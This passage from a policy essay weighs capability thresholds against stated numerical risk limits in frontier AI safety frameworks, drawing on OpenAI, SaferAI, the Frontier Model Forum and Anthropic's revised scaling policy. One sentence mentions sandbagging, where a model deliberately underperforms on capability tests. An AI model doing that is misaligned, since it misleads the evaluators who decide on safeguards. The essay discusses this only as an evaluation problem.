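| Risk | The estimated probability and severity of harm | Most directly linked to harm | Hard to estimate reliably |

The forum defends capability thresholds as the best choice for now, calling them "an effective compromise" between the other two. It accepts that risk thresholds could become a more direct basis for decisions once estimates are robust.

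The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the first of two steps. After a model crosses one, the developer must use a separate threshold to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The forum gives OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" as an example of this second kind. SaferAI could accept nearly all of this description, since it objects that OpenAI defined the first threshold in some detail but hardly defined the second.

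Besides the disadvantage to a careful company whose rivals have weaker safeguards, the same report warns that a developer might be unable to maintain a fixed risk standard without an industry-wide or international one. The opposite danger is that small marginal increases in risk gradually add up, which the forum calls "risk creep". The forum leaves open whether standards should be fixed or moving.

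A simple example shows when the argument about competitors works. Suppose a careful company's model adds a 0.2% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, a careless rival's adds 0.5%, and each has half the users. Suppose also that risk is proportional to the number of users, and that all the careful company's users would move to the rival if it withdrew. Withdrawing to keep to a strict limit would then raise the total yearly risk from 0.7% to 1%.

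But attackers can choose their service, and most would probably have picked the careless rival already, in which case the withdrawal would change little. The argument is stronger when it concerns a company's influence. A careful company that falls behind may lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models or to shape what other companies do.

Anthropic used this version of the argument in February 2026, when it loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had matched capability levels with required safeguards, and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI post by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Anthropic (2026) added that governments had moved slowly and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one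 company alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

Anthropic also found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

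Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months that assess the overall level of risk.

Anthropic's experience only partly supports OpenAI's case. It is good evidence that a company may not keep a strict commitment that its rivals don't share. But the commitments Anthropic loosened were tied to capability thresholds, so the problem isn't specific to limits on risk. Anthropic also responded by assessing overall risk more openly, which is a little closer to what SaferAI wants, although Anthropic still states no numerical limit.

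A company worried about competitors could publish two risk limits. The first would apply if other leading developers accepted the same limit, and the second would be a higher one that it would never exceed, whatever they did. This would let it respond to rivals while still showing outsiders the most risk it would accept.

### Are risk estimates too uncertain?

The Frontier Model Forum's main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks well enough. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of failure because they have data on past flights and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little history to learn from, and their models may fail in unfamiliar ways. The danger also depends on how the rest of society responds. Unlike metal fatigue, attackers adapt to precautions by looking for ways around them.

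The time needed to estimate risk is also a problem. OpenAI says it needs tests that keep up with frequent releases, because it can now improve models without major new training runs. SaferAI's experts needed eight weeks to estimate the risk from one kind of cyberattack. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first public warning.

The reply is that capability thresholds also depend on risk estimates. OpenAI sets its High and Critical thresholds where it thinks a capability would lead to a "meaningful" increase in the risk of severe harm. It can't judge whether an increase is meaningful without some estimate of how likely the harm is. If that estimate is badly wrong, the threshold is in the wrong place, and precise testing won't reveal the mistake.

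Even a very uncertain risk estimate can be enough to decide whether to go ahead with a release. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from a release between 0.02% and 4%, a range as wide as the one in SaferAI's model of ransomware. A company with a limit of 5% could go ahead, and one with a limit of 0.01% would have to stop. A company with a limit of 0.1% would need a rule for doubtful cases, such as adding safeguards until the top of the range fell below the limit. That company would face a harder decision because of the uncertainty, but it would know what further evidence to look for.

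Capability tests are uncertain too, as Anthropic found in biology, and they may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI already studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. When OpenAI can't overcome sandbagging, its framework lets it assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Researchers could treat uncertain risk estimates the same way.

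The argument from uncertainty therefore supports using capability thresholds for everyday decisions, as Koessler and her co-authors also recommend, but it doesn't justify leaving the risk tolerance unstated. A company can say how much risk it would accept before it knows exactly how much it is taking.

### False precision and gaming

A figure such as 0.1% can look more scientific than the guesses behind it. It also gives the company a target to aim for, and people who want a release can bring an estimate below the limit without making outrageous assumptions. If a risk model multiplies five numbers, an auditor might find each reduction of a fifth reasonable, but all five together cut the result by about two thirds, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33.

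A company can avoid some of the false precision by using rough numbers. It could say that it accepts around a 1 in 1,000 chance of severe harm per year, and publish its estimates as ranges. Even a rough figure would distinguish it from a company that accepts 1 in 20.

Gaming is harder to prevent, though it affects capability thresholds too. Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund say this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Anthropic says it took a precautionary approach in unclear cases, but another company might not.

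OpenAI doesn't specify in advance how many tests a model must pass before the company calls it High, so it can choose the more cautious reading of the results, as it did with Astra in biology, or the less cautious one. If a model has a 70% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has about a 24% chance of being labeled High when it must pass all four, and about a 92% chance when two passes are enough.

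One advantage of capability thresholds is that an outside laboratory with access to a model can repeat a test and compare the scores. Outsiders can't check a risk estimate by repeating a catastrophe, so they can only challenge its assumptions or produce an estimate of their own. This is a good reason to publish test scores alongside any risk estimate. The scores are less useful once a model has crossed its threshold, because the decision then depends on how much risk remains.

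### Legal and public attack

Fear of legal action and public criticism would be an understandable reason to leave out a number, though OpenAI's framework doesn't mention it. A company that published a tolerance of 0.1% per year could expect headlines about the thousands of deaths it was willing to risk. After a disaster, victims' lawyers could use the figure to argue that the company knew about the danger and accepted it. California's law adds to the legal risk, since it is easier to prove that a company broke a promise when the promise is precise.

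The first company to publish a number for its risk tolerance would be the most exposed to criticism, even if it was the most careful. Its competitors might accept ten times as much risk, but critics would have no number to quote against them. Anthropic's experience suggests that clear promises can hurt the company that makes them. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic when it dropped its commitment to pause. The old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors didn't adopt similar ones, but Anthropic had given the impression that the commitment was binding.

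These drawbacks help explain why a company would stay silent, but they fall on the company. Everyone else bears the risk and gains nothing when the company hides how large it is. Silence may not protect the company for long either, because a court can order it to hand over internal documents, and a private estimate that surfaced after a disaster could look worse than a public one.

The leading companies could also reduce the exposure by publishing their limits together, so that no single company stood out, or by giving them to a regulator in confidence. OpenAI must already send its full European framework to the EU's AI Office, which could check a numerical limit in the framework without publishing it. Confidential disclosure would leave the public uninformed, but it would address most of the worry about headlines and still let someone outside the company compare its decisions with its limit.

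Legislators could help too, by protecting companies that state a limit honestly and report when they exceed it.

### Who may set the limit

The last argument is that if a company announced that a 0.1% yearly chance of mass deaths was acceptable, people could fairly ask who had given it the right to decide. Most of those who would bear the risk are not its customers, and many live in countries where it has no office.

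The industry accepts much of this. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers can be open about their thresholds, but the final decision about acceptable risk needs public debate and "appropriate governance structures". In November, Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to act quickly, set common rules for AI companies, and strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. SaferAI's researchers also want regulators to set the limit eventually.

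The argument that OpenAI has no right to announce a risk limit, such as 0.1%, also counts against applying one without announcing it. When OpenAI releases a model with some remaining risk, it decides for the public that the risk is acceptable. Leaving the limit unstated makes the lack of authority worse, because people can't object to a figure they have never seen.

Taken strictly, the argument implies that no company should release a High or Critical model until a public body has approved the remaining risk. OpenAI doesn't draw that conclusion. Its proposals for government testing would move in that direction, but its own leadership authorized the release of Astra.

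Someone who defends OpenAI's silence could still say that a company's stated risk tolerance might influence the law too much. Many regulators in other industries seem to have copied their limits from existing ones. If OpenAI announced that it accepted a risk of 1% per year, a government with little expertise might treat 1% as normal, and the company would have set public policy after all.

That is a reason for a company to present its limit carefully. It could call the figure provisional, explain how it weighed the benefits against the harm, and promise to replace it when a regulator sets a stricter one. An unstated limit can influence the law too. If powerful models are already in wide use when a government begins to regulate them, it may accept the level of risk that companies have been taking. If companies had published a number, legislators would at least know how much risk they were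 accepting.

OpenAI's own advice to governments supports setting a provisional figure for risk tolerance. In its paper on democratic governance, OpenAI argues that policymakers should agree on safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn, rather than wait for perfect ones. A company could set its risk tolerance in the same way.

### Where the two sides agree, and what could settle the rest

Both sides want developers to set thresholds before they need them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that without them, safety decisions "may become more ad hoc", and SaferAI wants a stated tolerance for a similar reason. Both sides also rely on capability tests and expect limits on risk to become more useful as estimates improve.

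Companies can also agree on capabilities more easily than on probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus among its members on a core threshold for biology. SaferAI could welcome that threshold as a starting point if the companies also said how much risk they would accept from a model that crossed it.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a company should state a risk limit while its risk estimates are still poor. Some of this disagreement depends on values, but experiments could help resolve the rest.

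OpenAI could test whether its wording is enough by giving the same Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report to several independent panels. Each panel would estimate the yearly chance of severe harm and decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. If panels with similar estimates nearly always reached the same decision, the wording would be working as a limit, and a numerical limit would add little. If panels agreed on the risk but reached different decisions, SaferAI would have direct evidence that the framework lacks a standard.

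Researchers could also test whether risk estimates are reliable. Catastrophes are too rare to check forecasts against, but ordinary cyberattacks are common. SaferAI has models of nine kinds of attack, and each gives a range that should contain the true damage 90% of the time. Researchers could publish forecasts for the coming year and compare them with the best available records. If the ranges were sound and the nine results were independent, there would be less than a 1% chance that five or fewer ranges would contain the true figure. Such a result would support OpenAI's reluctance to use these estimates. A good result would strengthen SaferAI's case in cybersecurity, but it would be weaker evidence about biology, where there are few attacks to count.

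Capability thresholds need a similar test, because the case for them depends on their being easier to apply. Several outside laboratories could independently assess whether the same model was High or Critical. Astra's results suggest they might disagree, since OpenAI's experts saw it defeat fully hardened targets and Irregular did not. If laboratories often disagreed, capability thresholds would lose much of their practical advantage over risk estimates.
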